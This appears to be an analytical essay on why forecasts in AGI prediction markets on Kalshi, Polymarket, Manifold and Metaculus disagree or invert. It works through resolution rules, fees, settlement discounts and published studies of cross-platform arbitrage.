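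| AGI before | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1% (1 November) | Deadline passed |
| 2027 | | 3% (9 May) |
| 2028 | 15% (29 October), 14% (4 November) | 15% (9 May) |
| 2029 | 25% (23 November) | 29% (18 April) |

The prices within each column were captured up to three and a half weeks apart, which could in principle hide an inversion. This is unlikely, because the prices for 2028 and 2029 were about 11 points apart in autumn and 14 in spring. The 2028 price moved by one point in the week between its two autumn captures, and the 2029 price moved by 4 points in five months. For the 2028 price to have exceeded the 2029 price, one of them would have had to move much further and then return.

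The autumn prices also come from both before and after a change in the rules. Before 2 November, nobody knew how the series would resolve, because RemNi had deleted the account. One moderator, who disclosed large bets on No, suggested making the markets copy another one based on a demanding Turing test. Several traders objected that such a test was irrelevant to AGI or too weak, since RemNi's description also requires a system that learns quickly and from experience. The moderators then attached the same baseline, a market on the specific year of AGI, to each of the 2027, 2028 and 2029 markets. The 1.1% price for 2026 is from before the change, and the 25% price for 2029 is from after it. The 2028 market has prices from before and after the change, and they barely differ.

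That common baseline helps keep the No resolutions consistent, but moderators would have to apply the same standard for a Yes in every market to preserve the nesting. A strict decision on 2028 and a lenient one on 2029 could produce a No followed by a Yes, which is consistent because AGI can arrive after the earlier deadline. But a Yes for 2028 and a No for 2029 would be inconsistent, and traders who thought this possible could justify pricing 2028 slightly above 2029.

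Unlike Kalshi's April curve, the spring prices for RemNi's markets are also a fairly plausible forecast. They imply a yearly chance of AGI arriving of about 5% for the rest of 2026, 12% for 2027 and 16% for 2028, in each case assuming it has not arrived earlier. One would expect such a rise from people who think AI will keep improving.

The price for 2028 didn't change, even though roughly half a year without AGI should by itself have lowered it by a few points. Manifold's price for 2029 rose over a similar period. Either traders became somewhat more optimistic, or nobody found it worth betting on No as the time ran down. The order of the prices isn't enough to tell which.

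In December 2025, Manifold's market using the Hendrycks definition had prices of 12% before 2027, 19% before 2028, 30% before 2029, 44% before 2030, 60% before 2032 and 70% before 2035. There was no inversion, although only 11 people had traded. The smallest difference between neighbouring deadlines was 7 points, so errors of 2 or 3 points would not have put the prices out of order. At the end of Kalshi's April ladder, the difference was less than 1 point.

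The implied yearly chances for that market are less regular. They start at roughly 12% for 2026, fall to 8% for 2027, and rise to 14% for 2028 and 20% for 2029. They then fall to about 15% a year for 2030 and 2031 and 9% a year for 2032 to 2034. With so few traders, a couple of bets may have produced both the dip and the peak, so neither is good evidence of how traders expect AI to progress.

### Probability left on past years

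Markets on the year of an event can be inconsistent in a different way. In one Manifold market, traders bet on the year when most researchers will agree that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists. In February 2026, its prices still implied a total probability of about 5.6% for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

If the winning answer is the year in which agreement forms, this is a real violation. By February 2026 most researchers had not agreed that superintelligence existed, so all three years should have been priced at zero. Buying one No share in each would cost 300 − 5.6 = 294.4 mana and pay 300, a sure gain of about 1.9% if the prices didn't move during the purchase.

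The question could also mean the year that researchers later identify as the one in which superintelligence first existed, in which case a past year could still be the correct answer. People do make such retrospective claims about AGI. For example, a trader on Manifold's 2027 AGI market posted a *Nature* article from February 2026 arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. For superintelligence, 5.6% would still seem far too high, but the outcome would be possible. The title alone fits the year of agreement better, though the creator's resolution rule would determine which reading applies.

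The meaning of the remaining probability depends on whether the list of answers is complete. If the list includes "later or never" and the past years can't win, the answers that can still win should total 100%, but they total only 94.4%. Suppose the answers up to some future year add up to a 30% chance of superintelligence by then. Removing the 5.6% on past years and rescaling the rest gives (30 − 5.6) / 94.4, or about 26%. If the list ends at a particular year without a "later or never" answer, people who expect a later date or none have no answer to choose. The probabilities would then describe only the cases in which one of the listed years wins, even if they totaled exactly 100%.

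### Errors made by price trackers

Some apparent violations come from sites that copy the market prices. One tracker reported that a contract had fallen by 64 points in a week, although its recorded high was 23%. A fall of 64 points has to start at 64% or higher, so at least one of these numbers was wrong. Traders did not cause this inconsistency and could not profit from it.

A likely cause is a confusion between rungs. The title of the PredictMarketCap page referred to an announcement before July 2026, but the first odds listed below it were 62%, the figure for January 2031, and the page also printed the rule for January 2031. On the same day, the July 2026 rung had only just risen to 14%. A program that stored 62% as the price of the July contract and later replaced it with the correct price would report a very large fall. This may explain the 64-point drop, although a data-entry error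 could have the same effect.

Combining prices from different days can also create an inversion. The January 2029 rung had a midpoint of 61 cents on 8 April, and the January 2030 rung stood at 57% on 28 March. Together they suggest a 4-point inversion that doesn't appear in either day's own figures. Mixing dates can hide an inversion as well. If the March figure for the July 2028 rung had been missing and someone had used April's 52% instead, the March inversion between the April 2028 and July 2028 rungs would have disappeared. Coinbase's page for the April 2028 rung listed a payout of $188 for $100, or about 53 cents a contract, but that price is undated, so it can't be compared with the price of any other rung.

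Mixing last trades with midpoints could create an inversion even within a single capture. In Octagon AI's April listing, the last trade for the January 2028 deadline was 50 cents and the midpoint for April 2028 was 49.

Two markets in RemNi's series on Manifold have the year 2033 in their web addresses. One is the actual 2033 market. The other appears between the 2034 and 2036 markets in the page's list of links, so it is presumably the 2035 market, created under the wrong year. A program that took deadlines from the addresses would find two prices for 2033 and none for 2035. If it used the 2035 market's price for 2033, it would probably place a higher number before the 2034 price and report a false inversion.

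## Why do markets on AGI by the same date disagree?

*When will any company achieve AGI?*, Solflare's June 2026 listing of Kalshi's contracts, showed a 71% chance of an announcement before 2030. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* has the same deadline but stood at 50%. Other forecasts for the end of 2029 are even lower.

| What has to happen before 1 January 2030 | Probability | Date of the figure |
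|---|---|---|
| Any company announces AGI (Kalshi) | 71% | June 2026 |
| Someone publicly demonstrates an AI that meets a list of expert-level criteria (Manifold) | 50% | Undated |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | 45% | June 2026 |
| A developer releases a system with an AGI score above 95% (Manifold) | 44% | December 2025 |
| Someone devises and announces "general AI" (Metaculus) | About 36% | August 2025 |

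The Metaculus figure is a rough estimate, interpolated linearly between the lower quartile and the median. Some of the spread may also come from the dates, which are up to ten months apart, but the differences between the events in the first column matter more. When two exchanges list almost the same question, their prices should nearly match. When one event includes another, the broader one should have the higher price. Markets that share only the name AGI can differ widely without contradicting each other.

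### OpenAI's announcement on two exchanges

In mid-June 2026, a price tracker showed a 5% chance on Kalshi and a 13% chance on Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. The two markets' rules differ slightly. Kalshi requires OpenAI to announce that "they have attained AGI" and verifies the outcome "from OpenAI", according to Solflare's copy of the rule for the 2030 deadline. In Struct's copy of Polymarket's rule, the announcement can come from "OpenAI or an official representative", the company must have "created" an AGI, and a consensus of credible reporting can help determine the outcome.

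These differences make Polymarket's event slightly broader. If OpenAI's chief executive told an interviewer that the company had built AGI, and newspapers reported this as an announcement, Polymarket's contract might pay out while Kalshi waited for something more official. A Kalshi staff member would decide, according to *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets. The column points out that exchanges resolve thousands of markets a month, so at least one is likely to depend on an edge case like this.

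Still, an 8-point gap seems too large for two such similar rules. Some gap is reasonable, because a loose remark in an interview is probably more likely than a formal declaration. But if every announcement that counts on Kalshi also counts on Polymarket, the two prices imply an 8% chance of an announcement that counts only on Polymarket. That is about 60% of the total probability implied by Polymarket's price.

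Part of the gap had opened that day, when Kalshi's price fell 3.7 points from almost 9%. Polymarket's Yes shares had traded between 11.5 and 13 cents for the past six days, so the gap was probably about 4 points the day before. In December 2025 The Information reported that prices on the two exchanges implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would make the announcement in 2026, which suggests the gap was no more than 4 points then too.

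To profit from the June gap, a trader would buy Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket. Suppose she could buy Yes at 5 cents and No at 88 cents, the price several buyers had paid that week. The pair would cost 93 cents and pay $1 if both contracts resolved the same way, so she would earn 7 cents, or 7.5%, before fees. At Kalshi's price from the previous day, she would earn about 3 cents. The tracker showed only one price for Kalshi, which may not have been the ask. If the ask was 12 cents or more, she would earn nothing.

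She also risks the two contracts resolving differently because their wording differs. The pair pays $2 if only Kalshi's contract resolves Yes and nothing if only Polymarket's does. Because Polymarket's rule is broader, she is more likely to lose everything than to collect $2. The trade is still worth making if she puts the chance of that loss below 7%, but it would guarantee a profit only if the broader contract were the cheaper one.

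### How far apart are prices for the same event?

Gebele and Matthes call the underlying problem semantic non-fungibility. Two contracts may have the same payout, but traders can't exchange one for the other because each platform defines the event in its own words. A prediction contract is identified only by its text, without the universal code that many financial assets have, so a trader with Yes on one exchange and No on the other has to hold both until they settle.

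To find out how common such pairs are, Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten real-money platforms, covering 2018 to August 2025. Comparing every event with every other would have meant billions of comparisons, so they narrowed the field in steps:

1. They kept only pairs from different platforms that belonged to the same subject category and were open at overlapping times.
2. They turned each market's title, description and rules into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and kept the 20 nearest neighbours of each market.
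3. A language model compared the rules of the remaining pairs. It judged whether the two markets would always resolve alike, or whether a Yes on one would guarantee a Yes on the other.
4. A human annotator labelled 1,000 of the difficult cases. The agreement score was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

About 6% of the events had an equivalent or nested counterpart on another platform. These events tended to be prominent and stay open for weeks, whereas the median market lasted little more than a day. Even among the most heavily traded pairs, prices would typically have had to move 2–4% to eliminate the sure profit left after estimated costs. Many gaps lasted for almost as long as both markets were open, and the same platform usually had the higher price throughout.

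The largest example of markets disagreeing about the same event is the 2024 US presidential election, on which people traded $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. Before election night, the two prices for a Trump victory differed by about 3 cents on average after costs, and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods. Polymarket's contract depended on the television networks' calls and Kalshi's on the inauguration. A winner could die or be kept from office in between, but that risk seems too small to explain a 7-cent difference.

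Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who always put her money into the equivalent pair with the highest yield and held it until settlement. She would have gained 1,219% in 800 days from 15 trades, or about 19% per trade. The simulation is weak evidence of what a real trader could have earned, because it uses midpoint prices and assumed costs, not the offers that were actually available. It assumes a one-cent spread on both Kalshi and Polymarket, but the median spread on Kalshi's any-company ladder was 5 cents in April 2026.

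The test for equivalence was also fairly generous. The language model had instructions to treat pairs as equivalent where a rule didn't address something, and to ignore contrived edge cases. Both the model and the human annotator missed the difference between the two New York weather stations. Some of the measured 2–4% may therefore reflect real differences between the rules. The two OpenAI contracts would probably count as equivalent by the same standard. Their gap of about 4 points before Kalshi's fall looks ordinary compared with these results, but a gap of 8 points looks large.

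The study left out Manifold and Metaculus because nobody risks real money there, so it doesn't show how large the gap typically is in most of the comparisons people make between AGI forecasts.

### OpenAI or any company

Kalshi's any-company contract also pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, so its price minus the OpenAI contract's price is the implied chance that another company announces AGI by the deadline and OpenAI does not. The table uses OpenAI contract prices from 3 April 2026 and any-company midpoints from 8 April.

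| Deadline | Any company | OpenAI | Another company but not OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 25.5% | 15% | 10.5% |
| Before 2028 | 45.5% | 26% | 19.5% |
| Before 2030 | 61.5% | 44% | 17.5% |

The last column can fall at later deadlines because OpenAI may announce AGI after a competitor does. Between the 2028 and 2030 deadlines, OpenAI's probability rises by 18 points and the any-company probability by 16. Together, these prices imply at least a 2% chance that another company announces AGI by the end of 2027 and OpenAI follows in 2028 or 2029, which is a sensible belief. By June, the 2030 prices were 71% for any company and 45% for OpenAI, so the chance that only other companies would announce AGI by that deadline had grown to 26%.

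The any-company contract covers far more than OpenAI's best-known competitors. Under the rule that Solflare reproduces, a private company qualifies if its existence is verifiable and at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its financing, valuation or corporate profile. Nobody has to test the company's claim to have achieved AGI, so a start-up seeking publicity could settle the contract with a press release. This is probably one reason the contract has the highest price in the first table.

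The OpenAI contract could pay in two cases where the any-company contract would not. First, the any-company rule counts only announcements made "after market issuance", while Solflare's copy of the OpenAI rule has no such condition. If OpenAI had made a qualifying statement before Kalshi issued the any-company contract, only the OpenAI contract would pay. A clear earlier statement would already have settled the OpenAI contract, so this difference now matters only if Kalshi decides to accept an old, ambiguous remark.

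Second, the any-company rule excludes claims to "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems, while the OpenAI rule in Solflare's copy has no list of excluded phrases. If OpenAI claimed an "AGI-level" system, Kalshi might conceivably accept the claim for the OpenAI contract but reject it for the any-company contract. Neither exception seems likely enough to shift prices by more than about a point. The prices are 10 to 26 points apart in the expected direction.

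### An announcement, a score or a judgement

A contract on an announcement of AGI can pay out when no AGI exists, as with the start-up's press release, or fail to pay out because a company has kept its AGI secret. A trader commenting on Manifold's market for AGI before 2028 argued that companies will have stronger reasons to "go dark" once AI systems begin to improve themselves, because competitors can now copy their advances so quickly. The contract's price may therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the probability of AGI itself.

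RemNi's markets on Manifold require that someone create AGI and announce it publicly. In April 2026, the market for "before 2029" was at 29%, while the midpoint of Kalshi's any-company market for the same deadline was 61%. If nearly every case that satisfies RemNi's rule would also satisfy Kalshi's, about half of the announcements that Kalshi's traders expect would not count as AGI on Manifold. This inference is loose because the two markets have different traders, and only Kalshi's traders risk real money. Still, the two prices don't contradict each other if traders expect many companies to announce AGI too early.

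Markets on Manifold also disagree with each other. In December 2025, The Information reported that traders there saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. That same month, traders in Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* put the chance of AGI before 2035 at 70%. They priced 2030 at 44% and 2032 at 60%, which implies even odds at around autumn 2030, more than five years before 2036. Both figures come from play-money bets on the same site, so the difference isn't explained by the currency or the exchange.

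The definition of AGI each market uses may explain much of the disagreement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It gives GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, a score of 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 57%. At that pace, a system would reach 95% in the second half of 2028. A trader can extrapolate from these scores without deciding whether the AI could replace an office worker or run a company, because the definition deliberately excludes economic effects.

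The last points may be much harder to gain than the first. Because the ten abilities count equally, a system that scores zero on storing long-term memories could not exceed 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues name this ability as a particular weakness of current systems. To pass 95%, a system needs more than half marks on every ability. The traders seem to allow for this, since their even-odds date is about two years later than the date given by the straight line. But there were only 11 traders, so the gap between the two Manifold forecasts may also be due to who happened to bet.

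### The moderators' rule for RemNi's markets

In November 2025, the moderators chose Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* as the baseline for RemNi's markets. They can use it to resolve a market No, but if it records AGI before the deadline, they still have to make their own decision on whether to resolve it Yes.

RemNi's market should therefore never have a higher probability than the baseline for the same period, and its price has to reflect both whether the baseline records AGI and whether the moderators agree. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that the baseline will record AGI before 2028, and a 75% chance that the moderators would then agree. She should value RemNi's 2028 market at 15%, which was its price in May 2026. Another trader might also arrive at 15% by thinking that AGI is much more likely and that the moderators are much stricter.

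The baseline's creator, dreev, built it around the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer would choose over a person for remote work. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human does not count. RemNi's original description has no such condition, so under the moderators' rule the market could resolve No even if a slow, expensive system could do everything RemNi asked for.

In another respect, the baseline may be too easy. A trader on Manifold's 2026 market objected that an AI could do remote work without learning quickly or from experience, though RemNi's description requires both. The moderators could consider this in their second look.

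The baseline market's definition was unfinished when its creator last updated it in April 2025. The criteria were to come from a paper by the AI company Google DeepMind, but it was still undecided whether an AI would have to be competent, expert or virtuoso by the paper's standards. The creator, also a Manifold moderator, warned people not to trade until the definition was settled, but some traded anyway. Dreev, the moderator with the large No positions in RemNi's series, also bets in the baseline market but has promised to pass the final decision to someone else if needed.

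Some traders thought RemNi's absence had already lowered the prices. One on Manifold's 2027 market attributed an earlier fall to the expectation that moderators would be "predictably more conservative" than the creator. Another attributed it to fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model. The price for 2028 hardly moved when the rule was introduced, so traders had either expected something similar or cared less about the definition than their comments suggest.

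### "By 2030" and "before 2030"

The Manifold market at 50% also uses "by 2030" in its title to mean "before 2030". Its rule requires a demonstration before 1 January 2030, so it should be compared with Kalshi's "before 2030" market, not the "before 2031" one.

Choosing the wrong year matters more on some ladders than on others. In June 2026 Kalshi's any-company contracts were at 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031, so the wrong choice would have changed the comparison by only 2 points. On the Hendrycks ladder, the probabilities for 2029 and 2030 differed by 14 points. The mistake is also particularly easy to make on that ladder, because each answer is labeled with only a year.

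### The Metaculus medians

The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared the medians of Metaculus' questions on weakly general AI and general AI, which at the time were 14 April 2026 and 26 January 2031, about 57 months apart. But the median on a question about the gap itself was 25.8 months.

This looks like an arithmetic error by the forecasters, but medians don't have to subtract. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds:

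| World | Weak AI arrives | Further gap | General AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | 10 years | Year 11 |
| B | Year 5 | 1 year | Year 6 |
| C | Year 9 | 2 years | Year 11 |
| Median | Year 5 | 2 years | Year 11 |

The median dates for the two arrivals are 6 years apart, although the median gap between them is 2 years. A forecaster who believed in these three worlds would still be consistent, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The difference between two averages does equal the average difference, which is 4⅓ years here.

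The example is extreme, but smoother forecasts have the same effect. Suppose weak AI has a constant chance of arriving each month, with a median wait of 26 months, and the gap between weak and general AI independently follows the same pattern. The median wait for general AI is then about 63 months, so the two medians are 37 months apart even though the median gap is 26. That 11-month difference would account for about a third of the discrepancy in the forum post.

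The real forecast has a longer tail than this example. In July 2025, Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median of 30 months, with quartiles of 8 and 120 months. The upper quartile is four times the median, whereas a constant monthly chance would make it twice the median. Forecasters gave a 12% chance to a gap of more than 50 years. If the wait for weak AGI and the wait after it are independent, this longer tail makes the median date for general AI even later.

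The quartiles also allow a test of whether the forecasts are consistent. There is a 75% chance that weak AI arrives by its upper quartile, and a 75% chance that the gap between weak and general AI is no longer than its own upper quartile of 120 months. The chance that both are true is at least 50%, however the two are related, so the median date for general AI cannot be later than the weak-AI upper quartile plus 120 months. By the same argument, it cannot be earlier than the weak-AI lower quartile plus 8 months. A 57-month difference between the medians satisfies both limits, however wide the forecast for weak AI is, so with the July 2025 quartiles these numbers would not prove an inconsistency.

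The forecasts may also disagree because different people answered the questions. One reader suggested this in the replies to the post and added that forecasters forget to update. A second reader suspected an unexploited arbitrage, though Metaculus has nothing to trade. By October 2025, 332 people had forecast the gap, compared with about 1,800 for weakly general AI by July 2026, so at most about a fifth of the larger group can have answered both. If people who expect rapid progress after the first AGI are more drawn to a question about that period, its median will be shorter than the larger group would have given.

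The questions may not refer to the same events. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks about the first "superintelligent AI". The forum post reports that this question used the same definition of strong AI as the general-AI question, but leaves unclear which definition of weak AI applied. If superintelligence is a higher standard than general AI, the gap should be longer, which makes 25.8 months harder to explain. But Metaculus' general AI must be able to assemble a model Ferrari with robotic equipment, and a superintelligent program might exist before anyone built a robot that could do so. A separate question about a superintelligent "oracle" had a median of 22.4 months.

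The mismatch has shrunk but not disappeared. In July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions gave medians of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI, about 50 months apart. The last available median forecast of the gap itself, from October 2025, was 32.6 months. The median for weakly general AI has moved more than two years later since the forum post, when it was April 2026.

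Even if Metaculus' dates were consistent with each other, they might be for a different question from the one Manifold's traders have in mind. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the AI that settles Metaculus' general-AI question will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The Metaculus question also has a robot requirement, which may make it too strict for other people. The baseline for RemNi's markets leaves out physical skills.

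## Why is a visible inconsistency not traded away?

Suppose that at the end of June 2026 the best bid for Yes on the January 2030 rung of Kalshi's any-company ladder was 70 cents, and the best ask for Yes on the January 2031 rung was 66 cents. These prices are invented but close to the real ones. That month the 2030 rung had a bid of 68 cents, and a listing showed the 2031 rung at 69%.

A trader who notices the inversion can buy No on the January 2030 contract for 30 cents and Yes on the January 2031 contract for 66. The pair costs 96 cents and is guaranteed to pay at least a dollar, for a minimum profit of 4 cents, or 4.2%. If she is paid the dollar in January 2030, three and a half years after buying, she earns about 1.2% a year. The trade does avoid the risk of conflicting resolutions that comes with betting on OpenAI's announcement across two exchanges.

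### Fees and the number of contracts

When a trader accepts a waiting offer, Kalshi charges a fee of

0.07 × p × (1 − p)

dollars for each contract bought at a price of p, and rounds the total up to the next cent. Kalshi gave this formula in a 2022 filing with its regulator, and Allium's *Kalshi Fees* still gave it in September 2026, with the warning that some products have their own schedules. On 100 pairs, the trader pays:

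| Contract | Price | Cost of 100 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, announcement before January 2030 | 30¢ | $30.00 | $1.47 |
| Yes, announcement before January 2031 | 66¢ | $66.00 | $1.58 |
| Total | 96¢ | $96.00 | $3.05 |

The fees take about three-quarters of the $4 profit, leaving her 95 cents on an outlay of $99.05, or about 0.27% a year. A smaller order does worse because the fees round up. On a single pair, each fee rounds up to 2 cents, leaving no profit.

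Near these prices, traders can therefore profit from an inversion only if it exceeds about 3 cents. The threshold is highest, at 3.5 cents, when both rungs are near 50 cents, and falls to about 1.3 cents when both are near 10. In the real June case, the bid on the January 2030 rung was 68 cents, so the ask on the January 2031 rung would have had to be 64 cents or lower for a trader to profit.

She could pay lower fees by posting her own offers and waiting for someone to accept them. According to River Markets, the rate for such orders is 1.75% instead of 7%, which would reduce the fees on 100 pairs to 77 cents. But one order might fill before the other, and if the other price then moved away from her offer, she would be left with an ordinary bet on AI.

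The small number of contracts matters even more than the fees. In April 2026 the market for the January 2030 deadline had open interest of about $1,500. If that figure counts each contract at the dollar it pays, traders held about 1,500 contracts in total. Buying that many pairs at the invented prices would cost $1,486 including fees and guarantee a profit of $14.38. At 4% a year, the same money would earn roughly $220 elsewhere by January 2030.

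She would likely make even less than $14.38, because the best bid and ask would probably cover far fewer contracts and her own purchases would gradually close the gap. With 200 pairs she would make $1.91, which is little for the work of finding the inversion and reading two resolution rules, even if she got the money immediately.

### When the guaranteed dollar arrives

The wait depends on whether a contract pays as soon as the event happens or only at its deadline.

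| First announcement | If contracts settle on the announcement | If contracts pay only at their deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | $1 at the announcement | $1 in January 2031 |
| During 2030 | $1 in January 2030 and $1 at the announcement | $1 in January 2030 and $1 in January 2031 |
| Later or never | $1 in January 2030 | $1 in January 2030 |

If the contracts settle when the announcement is made, the trader always receives the guaranteed dollar by January 2030. If they pay only at their deadlines, an announcement before January 2030 makes her wait until January 2031, because her January 2030 No is worthless and her January 2031 Yes can't pay yet. The market price implies a 70% chance of this. She would then earn 0.9% a year before fees and 0.2% after.

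Kalshi's rules favour her. Its terms for a related AI contract set a latest expiration date but move expiration earlier if the event occurs, and Kalshi settles no later than the following day unless the outcome is under review. Another of its AI contracts has the same clause, which agrees with the early-closing rule in Octagon AI's listing of the AGI ladder. A review could still delay payment, and a company's disputed claim to have achieved AGI could well prompt one.

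Early settlement also makes the average wait shorter than three and a half years. If the chance of an announcement is the same every month and the cumulative chance reaches 70% by January 2030, her dollar arrives after about two years on average. Her return is then about 2% a year before fees and 0.5% after. This is better than the worst case, but still less than a 4% savings account would pay.

### The settlement discount

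The wait affects prices directly as well as discouraging people from correcting them. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, a June 2026 paper by Gebele and Matthes, gives the price of a contract as

P = E[X] × D(τ).

Here E[X] is the expected payoff, which for a yes/no contract is the probability, and τ is the time until payment. D(τ) is at most one. The settlement discount is how far D(τ) lowers the price below the probability. At a constant annual rate r, D(τ) equals e^(−rτ).

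D is hard to measure because a price of 96 cents could reflect either a 96% chance or a certain payout that arrives late. Gebele and Matthes therefore looked for contracts whose outcome was hardly in doubt. One example is Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where No traded at around 96 cents for months. A buyer at that price would earn 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year.

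Their data covered Polymarket's markets up to the end of 2025. They kept markets that were open for at least two weeks and in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven consecutive days, and they dropped those whose prices later reversed sharply. For each length of time until settlement, they used the highest prices to estimate the value of a dollar guaranteed at settlement, because those prices are the least likely to reflect real doubt about the outcome.

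They then used 154,298 daily observations of 4,273 markets to check whether the discount could explain why distant contracts look underpriced. Among contracts at 90 cents or above, the favoured side won more often than its price implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 cents for every additional 100 days until settlement. Dividing each price by the estimated discount reduced this growth by 48% to 88%, depending on how high a price had to be to count as certain.

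The strictest cut-off implied an average rate of 3.1% a year and gave the 48% reduction, while the loosest implied 6.9% and gave the 88%. A looser cut-off lets in more contracts with some real doubt about the outcome, and the method counts that doubt as part of the discount, so the 48% is the safer estimate. Gebele and Matthes also estimated the discount on four-fifths of the events and applied it to the remaining fifth, where the reductions were slightly larger, at 56% to 93%. This makes it less likely that the curve merely fitted its own data, but the estimated discount still includes doubt about outcomes.

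The reduction applies to how the gap grows with time, not to the total error of the forecasts. The correction improved the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome, by less than 1% at every distance from settlement. That comparison put everything beyond 180 days into one group, so a discount for three or four years is an extrapolation. The rate could well be different for a rung at 70 cents whose outcome is very uncertain.

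Kalshi's discount may also be smaller. Near-certain contracts stayed closer to a dollar there than on Polymarket, which would make sense if Kalshi pays interest on the money behind a position. But the exchanges differ in many other ways, so the difference could have other causes. If the trader with 100 pairs earned as much interest on Kalshi as she could elsewhere, waiting would cost her nothing, and the remaining 95 cents would be a real gain.

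### A correct price can be in the wrong order

Now suppose that contracts paid only at their deadlines. Traders believe there is a 70% chance of an announcement before January 2030 and a 71% chance before January 2031, and they require 4% a year. In June 2026 the two prices would be

- 0.70 × e^(−0.04 × 3.5) = 60.9 cents
- 0.71 × e^(−0.04 × 4.5) = 59.3 cents

The contract with the later deadline is 1.6 cents cheaper, even though every trader thinks it more likely to pay and none has made an error. The extra year of waiting lowers its price by about 4%, while the higher probability raises it by only 1.4%. For it to cost at least as much as the earlier contract, traders would have to put the probability for January 2031 at 72.9% or higher.

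The effect is proportional to the price, so it is much weaker on a ladder's early rungs. If the earlier rung had a probability of 10%, the next year would need to add only 0.4 points to prevent an inversion. Inversions from discounting should therefore appear mainly among the late, expensive rungs, where Kalshi's any-company ladder was almost flat in April.

The formula is hard to apply at prices like these, though. At a 70% probability and a 4% rate, Yes is worth 60.9 cents to a buyer and No is worth 26.1, a total of 87 cents, but the exchange has to collect a full dollar to create the two contracts. Two people who agree on the 70% would therefore not trade with each other at any price, and Yes could be priced anywhere from 60.9 to 73.9 cents without either of them wanting to buy Yes or No. The inversion of 1.6 cents appears if buyers of Yes get their full discount at both deadlines, while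 buyers of No accept a poor return because they disagree about the probability or don't mind the wait.

When contracts settle on the announcement, discounting can't justify an inversion. Whenever the January 2030 Yes pays, the January 2031 Yes pays on the same day. The January 2031 Yes also pays if the first announcement comes during 2030, so it can't be worth less at any interest rate. Kalshi's contracts appear to work this way, so an executable inversion on its ladder would be a real mispricing.

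Correcting the inconsistency could still be a bad investment. Assuming the same steady monthly chance of an announcement as before, the guaranteed dollar is worth about 92 cents today, discounted at 4%, while the pair costs 99 cents with fees. The trader can make up the difference only if the first announcement comes in 2030, which would pay her a second dollar. She would need to put the chance of that at about 8%. But she would then put the chance of an announcement before January 2031 at 78%, and buying only Yes for that deadline, at 66 cents, would be more attractive.

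People who already hold the January 2030 Yes can do better by selling it for 70 cents and buying the January 2031 Yes for 66. After fees they gain about 1 cent per contract immediately, with no extra money tied up, and the new contract pays in every case where the old one would have. Likewise, anyone about to buy Yes gets a better deal on the later rung, and anyone about to buy No gets one on the earlier rung. An executable inversion of 4 cents can therefore last only while few such people are looking at both rungs, which is plausible with so few contracts outstanding.

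### Trades that did not close the gap

The best direct test of whether trading removes an inconsistency comes from the 2012 American presidential election. In *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, Rothschild and Pennock (2012) compared Intrade and Betfair, two exchanges that listed the same contracts at different prices. On 16 August, for example, they bought a contract on Barack Obama's victory for 56.6 cents on Intrade and sold it for 63.7 cents on Betfair.

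The researchers chose two contracts with price gaps between the two exchanges large enough to cover transaction costs. On each of eight days, they picked one contract at random, traded it on both exchanges and left the other alone for comparison. They invested $3,686 in total, with an expected return of 6.38% over three months after transaction costs.

The gaps didn't close, and during the day they widened in six of the eight contracts that Rothschild and Pennock traded and in five of the eight that they left alone. The largest gap appeared at midnight after the experiment ended. Eight days are too few to measure a small effect on prices, and Rothschild and Pennock never tried to buy everything on offer. But their completed trades show that the opportunities were real.

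They also found more contracts for sale than the order books displayed. On six of the eight occasions on Intrade, the gap between the bid and the ask left room for an order, and on four of those they bought for less than the ask. Twice they bought more than the displayed quantity at the ask, and within minutes new offers replaced the contracts they had bought. Kalshi's AGI ladder might also have more contracts for sale than it displays, in which case a calculation from displayed quantities understates the profit. However, a presidential election attracts far more traders, so the same multiple may not apply.

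Rothschild and Pennock estimated that a trader could have made $15,000 to $20,000 over the final months of the campaign. They suggest that the opportunity was too risky and expensive for small investors, who faced higher fees and currency risk, and too small to interest institutions. The AGI trade's guaranteed return after fees is about 0.27% a year, roughly a hundredth of the election trade's 6.38% in three months when compounded over a year. If a gap that large survived in a heavily traded election market, a gap of a few cents on a distant AI rung could survive too. The comparison is imperfect because the AGI trader needs only one account and one currency.

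Intrade itself had a closer parallel to a date ladder. On the morning of 18 September 2011, a trader could buy a contract on a Democratic Party victory at 49.1 cents and sell one on an Obama victory at 50.1. Obama could hardly win without his party, so the party's contract should have had the higher price. The two trades tied up 99 cents and would pay at least a dollar after the election nearly 14 months later, a return of about 0.9% a year. Even this return was not quite certain, because if Obama had died, Intrade would probably have settled his contract at the previous night's price.

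### Linked markets on Polymarket

More recent evidence shows plenty of arbitrage on Polymarket but very little between logically linked markets. Saguillo and colleagues searched markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025 for users who had bought a set of contracts within about an hour at a total price that guaranteed a profit. They estimated total profits at $39.6 million.

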